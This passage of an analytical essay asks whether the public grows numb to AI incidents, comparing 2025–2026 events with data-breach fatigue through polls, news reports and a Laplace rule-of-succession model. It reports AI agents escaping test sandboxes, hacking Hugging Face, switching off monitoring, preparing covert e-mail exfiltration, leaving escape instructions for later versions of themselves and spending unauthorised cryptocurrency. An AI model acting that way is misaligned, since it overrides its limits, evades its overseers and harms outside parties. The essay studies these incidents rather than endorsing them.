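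### Incidents that drew little notice

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, from the newsletter Digital Spirits, collects incidents from the nine months before July 2026 that it argues should have alarmed people. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude models for 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful attacks. The story made front pages and led to one subdued hearing in Congress, but it was nearly forgotten by the new year.

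Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including records of domestic violence victims. This was a huge data breach as well as an AI incident, but it got little coverage. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Mythos, had got out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to.

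The first case made front pages and the later ones didn't, which fits fatigue, but the way the news came out may also explain the difference. Little-known security companies supplied the details of the Mexican attack, and Anthropic put the Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page technical document. The newsletter was also looking for incidents that people had ignored.

People did react strongly to another AI incident that winter, one whose victims were obvious without an expert's explanation. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) describes how the chatbot Grok began producing sexualised images of real women and minors, by one estimate 6,700 an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it, the British media regulator opened an investigation, and Grok's developer, xAI, restricted the feature.

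Booth also reports figures from the AI Incident Database, which compiles its entries from news coverage. Reported incidents rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and by October 2025 that year's total had already passed 2024's. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, attributes part of the rise to journalists looking harder at AI. The press was therefore probably not losing interest in AI harms in general, although each incident could still have received less coverage.

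Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of scams grew. Journalists may have tired of the older harms, or those harms may have become rarer. We can't determine which from these counts because they come from a database compiled from news stories.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human help. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment that should have had no internet connection. The agents got out and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face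 Hack* (2026).

No human had told the agents to do this. Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* reports that OpenAI described the attack as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until July 19. Independent investigators estimated that about 700 agents took part, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*.

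This time the escape made the news. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on national television that it felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. On August 3 the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident. OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot", according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*.

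So the prediction on the book's website was wrong about this escape, though the page also said that clearer warnings might come. Gwern's claim that a developer will treat a warning shot as a minor bug doesn't fit OpenAI's response either.

Digital Spirits says it is odd that people were surprised at all, given what had already happened. It suggests they reacted because the attack was like science fiction coming true and because the company responsible explained that it mattered. But the incident was also more serious than the Mythos escape, because the agents broke into a well-known company using a previously unknown flaw. We can't separate the effect of OpenAI's announcement from that of the attack itself.

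Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and announced on July 30 that Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations three times. Meta disclosed a case in early August. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases at the three companies and also cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In that study, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent.

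The letters of August 3 were about OpenAI, although Anthropic had made the second announcement, about its own cases, four days earlier. Anthropic's cases appear to have been milder, and in some of the cases that companies disclosed that summer, someone had left a route to the internet open by mistake. If officials were starting with the worst case, their focus on OpenAI isn't a sign of fatigue.

### Old incidents in new headlines

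OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on August 26, along with a technical report. In mid-September it began publishing reports on other incidents under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first batch.

In October, OpenAI added four more incidents to its disclosure page, bringing the total to 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it.

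Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The new headlines every few weeks that autumn were therefore mostly about events from before the Hugging Face attack. Two decades earlier, California's new breach disclosure law had similarly made breaches seem to be getting more common.

The delay also makes fatigue harder to test for. People react to incidents in the order they hear about them, and by October the news included cases that might have caused alarm if OpenAI had announced them in June. When a company releases six reports together, each also gets only part of the attention.

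Other incidents disclosed that autumn happened outside OpenAI's tests or involved its own staff systems. An OpenAI agent gained access to data in Australia, according to the NDTV article that mentioned the MediSecure breach. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. On November 18 it disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them.

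OpenAI's conduct after July doesn't look like the carelessness Rehberger describes. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), Altman told a conference in November that the company had moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work. OpenAI also says it has cut off its models' access to the live internet during training and testing. Both are the company's own claims, and Altman spoke after California had sued over the attack.

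Rehberger's account may fit the events before July better. The attorneys general cited press reports of earlier "red flags", including an agent that had left instructions for later versions of itself on how to escape from OpenAI's systems. California alleges that the company ignored or missed such signs. That would be normalization of deviance if staff saw the signs and carried on because earlier tests had gone well, but poor monitoring if nobody was looking.

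### Concern in the polls

Americans were worried about AI before the Hugging Face attack. In Chapman University's 2026 survey of what people fear, two fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time, with harm to the political process third and harm to the economy seventh. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that Chapman collected the answers in the spring, so they predate the summer's incidents.

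The Pew Research Center found in 2026 that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from about 38 percent in late 2022, according to iDNES.cz's *Nadšení z AI rychle mizí i mezi mladými*. Pew had already measured 52 percent in the summer of 2023, so the whole increase came within a year of ChatGPT's release rather than building with each incident through 2026.

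That flat line is hard to interpret. People may have ignored three years of incidents, or the incidents may have sustained concern that would otherwise have faded.

Concern grew more among young adults. The share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. The most obvious reason is jobs, which people can worry about without hearing of an incident such as an escaped agent. The share of this age group who feared that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 63 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026.

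Some polls after July asked about dangers closer to the summer's events. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried in mid-September that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that most people in a Politico poll believed AI could destroy humanity. In October, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

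In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73 percent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Fewer saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs (65 percent) or of human extinction (33 percent). Most Americans probably hadn't thought much about AI hacking a few years earlier, so the summer's news seems to have reached them.

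But a single poll in October can't show how much opinion had changed since June. Warnings from prominent people may have affected opinion as much as the incidents did. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its September results as a response to a week of such warnings.

To test for fatigue, a pollster would have to ask the same question every week and measure how much worry rose after each disclosure. If worry about AI hacking rose by eight points after the Hugging Face news and by two after an equally serious case in October, that would suggest fatigue. But if worry was already at 90 percent by October, it had little room to rise.

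### Customers who carried on

Concern doesn't seem to have stopped people using AI. About half of Britons used it every week in the autumn of 2026 despite worries about privacy and trust, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. In the ABC poll, 57 percent of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but 50 percent thought it was good for them personally.

Frequent users are also less hostile to the industry. In Britain, 59 percent of adults had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, rising to 76 percent among people who never used AI, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. Daily users were the only group in which favourable opinions (41 percent) outnumbered unfavourable ones (34 percent). In Chapman's survey, people who used AI a lot also worried about it less.

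Using AI may make people less afraid of it, or people who fear it may avoid it. If use reduces fear, the public could become calmer because more people have an AI assistant at work. In a poll, that would look like fatigue with AI incidents, but the cause would be familiarity with the product.

Staying with OpenAI after July is also weak evidence of indifference, because its customers were not the victims of the attack. They had less reason to leave than TalkTalk's customers, who heard that their bank details might be at risk.

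None of these polls measured how many customers left OpenAI after the attack. We can't infer the number from the company's revenue either, because new customers can make up for those who leave, as they may have done at Optus. Researchers also can't compare victims with other customers, as the better breach studies did, because every OpenAI customer could hear the same news and none had more at stake than the others.

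### Whether officials grew more alarmed

Official action became more severe over the four months after the Hugging Face announcement:

| 2026 | New disclosures | Official action |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 to early August | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, then cases at Anthropic and Meta | House subcommittee and 15 attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| September and October | Ten more OpenAI incidents in two batches | Trump announces that tech leaders have agreed to police themselves |
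| November | Customer records taken from WorkOS, OpenAI's unsent e-mail programs | California sues OpenAI, Arizona confirms a criminal investigation |

The federal step was mild. The document that tech leaders signed at the White House in September left their companies to supervise themselves. Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax", described the document as a "constitution".

The states went further. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about safety. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. Two days later Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over signs that agents had broken into banks' networks, according to *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026),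 a report on the Vietnamese news site Soha.

The California case's potential cost to OpenAI is uncertain because it depends on how a court counts violations. According to CBS News, the suit alleges a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". If a court treated each of the 80 as one violation, the penalties would total at most $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it found that the company had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation, the penalties could reach $2.5 billion.

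The lawsuit shows that an AI incident can lead to serious official action, but it doesn't show that each new incident alarmed officials more than the last. California sued mainly over an attack that OpenAI had disclosed almost four months earlier, and state lawyers need time to prepare a case. State officials also had other reasons to distrust the company, since at least eight states were already suing it over claims that ChatGPT had harmed children and given dangerous advice to adults.

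Officials may also have responded to the accumulated total, as Bonta's figure of 80 suggests. This could produce stronger and stronger action even if each disclosure shocked people less. Suppose an attorney general sues once public pressure reaches 18 points. The first disclosure adds 10 points, the second 6 and the third only 3:

10 + 6 + 3 = 19

The lawsuit followed the third disclosure, which alarmed people less than a third as much as the first, but we can't tell how much each disclosure contributed to it. The same is true of Australia's penalties for Optus and Medibank, because parliament acted after both breaches.

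A fair test of fatigue requires two similar incidents some months apart, and the case at WorkOS, a company that provides software for developers, comes fairly close. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that an agent took customer records from one of the company's internal sales tools in October. A security researcher said the agent had escaped from a sandbox during a hacking test, much as OpenAI's agents had in July. But OpenAI is far more famous than the researcher or WorkOS, which few people outside the software industry have heard of. Even if the public paid far less attention to the October escape, that difference could explain it without any fatigue.

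## Which causes of breach fatigue carry over to AI incidents

Nobody has yet compared two AI incidents that are alike enough to test for fatigue, so any forecast has to rest on why people ignore breaches and whether the same reasons apply to AI incidents. If they do, people will probably come to ignore AI incidents too; otherwise, breaches are a poor guide. Researchers disagree about whether reactions to breaches ever shrank, but the causes matter even if they didn't, because resignation or a lack of alternatives can keep a reaction weak from the start. That would disappoint people who count on a warning shot to prompt action as much as a decline would.

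### Feeling powerless

Lutz and colleagues found that people in Germany who want control over their data but don't believe they can get it do less to protect it. Many Americans feel similarly about AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a Pew Research Center report by Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, found that 57 percent thought they had little or no control over the use of AI in their lives, and 61 percent wanted more. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 67 percent believed AI would have consequences beyond our control, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

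Many people also doubt that anyone else will control AI. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), 67 percent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies could develop it responsibly.

Most Americans expect AI to keep advancing whether or not they want it to. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, an analysis of polls, describes the public as anxious about AI but seeing its expansion as almost inevitable. The most detailed figures come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The survey covered "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and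 "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed them. For expert-level AI, 75 percent thought developers would build it and 15 percent thought something would prevent them. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67 and 23 percent.

Expecting a technology is different from expecting harm from it. Someone can be sure AI will advance and still think regulators could stop agents from escaping. But half the respondents expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards, which comes close to expecting harm.

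Respondents still wanted something done. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. They had rated lists of risks and benefits in the same survey, which may have affected these answers. Among those who knew most about what AI can already do, 86 percent expected expert-level AI, compared with 59 percent of those who knew least. The better-informed group was also more likely to support strong regulation, which is the opposite of what we would expect if believing that AI is inevitable made people give up.

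The remedy for an AI incident is also mostly political. Breach victims can freeze their credit files, but members of the public can't keep OpenAI's agents inside a test environment. It is therefore realistic for people to feel personally powerless, and this matters less if they still press governments to act. The low confidence in government is more worrying, because wanting regulation without expecting it to work is very close to the definition of resignation. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties' supporters.

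Some people think they can control their own use of AI. In Britain, 42 percent deliberately limit it, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). The survey sampled 2,055 adults in June, according to RAi UK (2026), which funds and coordinates research on responsible AI. This is evidence against complete resignation, but people's main reasons were privacy and security, and limiting their own use doesn't protect them from incidents such as an AI agent breaking into their hospital's network.

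If resignation carries over, worry should stay high after each AI incident while fewer people act on it. That prediction would be wrong if more people wrote to politicians about AI, joined campaign groups or chose candidates based on the issue. Polls are a poor substitute for counting these actions, because telling an interviewer that you support a pause in AI development takes no effort.

### Customers and bystanders

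Most victims of the Equifax breach had never chosen to be the company's customers, so they couldn't respond by taking their business elsewhere. People harmed by an AI system may be in the same position if they were bystanders rather than users.

A user can switch chatbots in a few minutes, and Euronews (2026) mentions a group called QuitGPT among the anti-AI movements forming by May 2026. But switching may not help with agents that escape, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed similar incidents in the summer of 2026. Customers who think every developer has this problem won't see a safer company to switch to.

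Having a good alternative may not make customers much more likely to leave after a breach. Home Depot's customers apparently kept shopping there after its breach whether or not they had a Lowe's nearby.

AI is also harder to avoid than a shop. Some respondents quoted in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* complain that companies force AI on them through search engines and built-in features. One had changed search engines and e-mail providers to avoid it. These are individual comments, so we can't estimate from them how many people would avoid AI if it were easier.

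Businesses may be more willing than individuals to switch suppliers, since they have staff who compare them and more to lose if an agent misbehaves on their network. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that 86 percent of business owners and executives agreed that full ownership and control of the AI they use should be a priority. That is only a stated preference, like shoppers' promises to avoid breached stores.

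Bystanders to AI incidents can't protect themselves by choosing a different product. Devlin (2026) writes in *Down with AI doom* that people use technology and also have it used on them, and that they are increasingly frustrated at having no say. Women didn't have to use Grok to appear in its sexualised images, and the Mexicans whose records an attacker stole with the help of Claude and ChatGPT could not have prevented the theft by using another chatbot. In this respect bystanders are worse off than a breached shop's customers, who had at least decided to shop there.

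The lack of alternatives carries over completely for bystanders. AI companies will lose few customers over harm to outsiders, so any pressure has to come from courts, governments or the victims. In July 2026 the victim was another company, whose chief executive could go on national television and was much better placed to keep people's attention than one of Equifax's 147 million victims.

OpenAI's subscription records could show that this is wrong for users. If cancellations jumped after July 21 at OpenAI but not at its rivals, and stayed high for months, customers were using the alternatives they had. Devlin has also called for giving bystanders a real way to opt out. If they got one and hardly anyone used it, the lack of one would not have been what kept them quiet.

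### Who pays for the harm

Banks and merchants absorbed most of the losses from identity theft, and American law limits what a cardholder can owe for fraudulent credit card charges to $50. Most breach victims therefore had little reason to stay angry, and any harm usually came long after the breach was reported.

Nearly all of these causes still apply when an AI incident ends in stolen data. A bank refunds a fraudulent charge whether a person or an AI agent stole the card number. Victims may get more spam a year later and never learn why. We should expect customers to react to an AI system stealing their records as they would to any other data breach.

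Victims of other kinds of harm have no general equivalent of the card refund. If someone else's agent wrecked a business's servers, the business would probably have to sue and prove what the agent did. Any civil penalties that California could win from OpenAI would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face.

How people react to an incident depends on how widely the losses are spread, as well as on who pays. If an agent caused $100 million in losses split evenly among 10 million people, each would lose $10, and most would never notice. The same total split among 1,000 small businesses would be $100,000 each, which would force some of them to close, and the victims would be far angrier.

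So far, most AI incidents have been closer to the first case. There are no reports of ordinary people losing money because agents broke into Hugging Face. The Grok images were different because they directly harmed identifiable people, and no refund could undo the damage. Two countries blocked the chatbot in response. This fits the idea that reactions depend on who bears the harm, although sexualised images of children would cause outrage in any case.

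Delay works differently for AI incidents. Breach victims hear about the breach first and may suffer fraud later, whereas many of OpenAI's incidents ended months before anyone outside the company heard about them, so the danger seemed to readers to have passed.

To test whether repaying victims quickly makes them less angry, researchers could look for two AI incidents with similar harm and publicity where only one group of victims was repaid quickly. Equal anger in both groups would count against this explanation.

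### Old stories and new ones

Breach announcements are usually similar. A company says that hackers took some data, apologises and offers credit monitoring. AI incidents have changed much more over a few years, from a chatbot that threatened users to agents that broke into another company without instructions. Habituation should weaken when the stimulus changes, so we would expect the strong reaction of July 2026 even if people had grown used to chatbots saying strange things.

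But one kind of AI incident has already begun to repeat, since several of OpenAI's disclosures involved agents getting past a restriction. An engineer would see evading a website's access controls and switching off monitoring as very different failures, but many readers will take both as another story about AI going rogue. Habituation also spreads to similar stimuli, so someone who no longer notices trains may not notice trams either. How quickly the public gets used to AI incidents therefore depends partly on how broadly people group them, and nobody seems to have measured that.

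How repetitive AI incidents become also depends on technical progress. As long as AI systems keep gaining abilities, they can fail in ways that people haven't seen before. If progress stalled, the same failures would recur and AI incidents would come to resemble data breaches more closely.

Researchers could test whether novelty matters by comparing the first AI incident of a given kind with a later one that did about as much harm. If the first drew no more coverage or worry, novelty isn't keeping reactions strong.

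### Competing for attention

With nine breaches a day, most can't get much attention, and Foerderer and Schuetz found that investors reacted far less to a breach when there was a lot of other news. AI as a subject doesn't have this problem yet. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

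People who are interested in AI aren't necessarily interested in AI incidents, though. That July, the Foundation for American Innovation reported that polled voters tended to worry more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control. Data centres have also become an issue in major political races. News of an escaped agent has to compete with these other concerns for public attention.

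Small AI incidents will probably get little coverage when there is other news, as small breaches do, while a disaster would still be covered. Researchers could adapt Foerderer and Schuetz's method to check whether AI incidents disclosed on busy news days get less coverage than equally serious ones disclosed on quiet days. If they don't, limited attention isn't the explanation.

### What a run of mild incidents teaches

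Investors seem to have learned from experience that most breaches cost little. People could learn a similar lesson from AI incidents that do no serious harm, and a simple model shows how quickly this can happen.

Take an observer who starts with no view about how likely an AI incident is to be severe, so that every probability p between 0 and 1 seems equally plausible. Then n incidents happen, all of them mild. If the true probability of a severe incident is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a long run of mild incidents very unlikely, so the observer gives high values less and less weight. The estimate for the next incident is the average of p using these weights:

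∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this Laplace's rule of succession, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It gives:

after 20 mild incidents: 1/22, or about 4.5 percent

after 200 mild incidents: 1/202, or about 0.5 percent

The observer now thinks a severe incident is about nine times less likely than before. They have paid attention to every incident and updated correctly, so the lower estimate isn't a sign of numbness.

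The calculation assumes that every incident comes from the same source of risk. This is roughly true of breaches. A theft of card numbers in 2014 did much the same harm as one in 2007, and banks handled it in much the same way. Thefts of health or genetic data are an exception, and people would be wrong to judge them by the record of card thefts.

The assumption is doubtful for AI because developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones. The attack on Hugging Face went much further than the Mythos escape that Anthropic had disclosed three months earlier. Suppose 180 of the 200 mild incidents involved chatbots that could only produce text, and 20 involved agents that could attack other computers. Only those 20 provide much evidence about agents, so the estimated chance that the next agent incident will not be mild should be 1/22 rather than 1/202.

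There may be no severe incidents for a long time even while the risk of one is growing rapidly. Suppose each generation of AI models causes 20 incidents, and the chance that an incident is severe starts at 1 in 100,000 and doubles with every generation. There is about an 80 percent chance that none of the 200 incidents in the first ten generations is severe. In that case, the run of mild incidents will have lowered the observer's estimate to 1 in 202, but the true chance for the eleventh generation is about 1 in 98.

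If developers get better at containing their models, the early record will instead overstate the danger. A record of old systems is therefore weak evidence about new ones, whether or not it is reassuring.

The observer also ignores how close each incident came to being severe. Two agents may escape without doing damage, one because it had no access to anything important and the other because someone happened to notice it in time. Laplace's rule counts both as mild. Airlines investigate near misses because a flight that lands safely can still reveal a serious danger, and people could treat AI incidents the same way.

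It isn't clear that the public has been learning that AI is safe. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the share of voters who say AI worries them has fallen over three years, to around four in ten. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. But in Pew Research Center (2026) surveys, concern about AI hardly changed between 2023 and June 2026. The improvements that the Foundation and Gallup found could also be due to more people using AI.

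These surveys mostly cover the period before the Hugging Face attack. Afterwards, the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. With samples of around 1,300, a three-point change could easily be due to chance.

Pollsters could test whether the public is learning from mild incidents as investors did by asking people, after each incident, how likely they think the next one is to do serious harm. If the answers didn't fall during a run of mild incidents, the public wouldn't be learning in this way. A fall wouldn't show that people were right to worry less, but worrying less would begin to look justified if several generations of more capable models were released without worse incidents.

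### Why even a grave incident might change little

Even if people never get used to AI incidents, a strong reaction may not change much. One argument is that by the time AI systems can kill many people, they will also be doing a large part of the economy's work and perhaps finding new medical treatments, so any single disaster will seem small compared with what people would lose by switching the systems off. Similarly, hardly anyone proposes banning cars, which kill around 40,000 Americans a year.

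Public opinion partly supports this. According to CBS News, very few Americans want to stop AI completely, because most think it can bring medical and scientific breakthroughs and that the United States must develop it faster than China. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83 percent of respondents considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Fear can also push a government to develop technology faster. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States spent more on rockets and science. An AI disaster blamed on China could have a similar effect.

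But while a technology's benefits are a reason not to ban it, they don't make regulation pointless. Governments required seat belts without banning cars. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, while 23 percent said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. Asked about slowing AI down, 55 percent called it a good thing and 13 percent called it a bad thing.

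Air travel is also very useful, yet regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after its second crash in five months. They had let it keep flying after the first. The second crash suggested a common cause and drew a much stronger response, whereas fatigue would have led to a weaker one.

The case for expecting little change after an AI incident is weak while people can easily replace the system, and gets stronger as they come to depend on it. Airlines could fly other aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded, but if thousands of hospitals and banks depended on one AI model, shutting it down might do more harm than the incident itself. Countries' responses to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster followed a similar pattern. Italy, which got little of its electricity from nuclear power, voted against it the following year and closed its reactors, while France, which got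 most of its electricity from nuclear power, kept building them.

### Why breaches may be the wrong comparison

People who reject the comparison altogether can point out that an AI agent can act on its own, unlike a stolen database. Breached retailers often present themselves as fellow victims, but OpenAI couldn't do so after the Hugging Face attack because its own agents were the intruders. An agent can also look for another way out after its developers have closed the first one, so people have more reason to keep worrying than they do after a retailer has fixed its tills.

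The possible harm is also much greater. A very bad breach exposes the private records of an entire country but leaves people alive. The harm an AI system might do has no such limit, and we can't learn from two decades of breaches how people would react to an incident that kills thousands.

AI also gets more political attention than data breaches do. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Donald Trump, have both called for federal action on AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in August 2026, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Leading AI companies were themselves asking for their industry to slow down, which no retailer ever asked Congress for.

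Of these three differences, severity is the most convincing. The political difference is weaker because attention can fade, and by September it had produced little federal action. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67 percent of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so it isn't obvious how an angry voter should vote. Agency matters a lot to anyone trying to prevent the next escape, but much less to someone whose records have leaked, because they get the same notice and the same spam whether or not the thief was human.

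Because of these differences, reactions to stolen databases are a poor guide to how people would react to an AI catastrophe. They are a better guide when the AI incident is small and the harm is familiar. The table therefore separates kinds of AI incident where a cause carries over to some more than others. The ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Cause | Strength of the breach evidence | Likelihood of carrying over to AI incidents |
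|---|---|---|
| Resignation and perceived inevitability | Moderate: many worried people do nothing, but nobody has shown that repeated breaches cause this | High for personal precautions, uncertain for political action |
| Missing alternatives | Moderate: some victims can't leave, but shoppers with a rival nearby also stayed | High for bystanders, low for users, who may stay anyway |
| Harm that is delayed, spread thin or paid by others | Good on who pays, indirect on how this affects reactions | High for stolen data, low for injuries or ruined businesses |
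| Loss of novelty | Weak: nobody has separated it from learning | Moderate for repeated escapes from tests, low for new kinds of failure |
| Divided attention | Good for investors, limited for customers | High for small incidents, low for a disaster |
| Learning that the harm is small | Moderate for investors, weaker for customers | High if incidents stay mild, but the lesson may be wrong for more capable systems |
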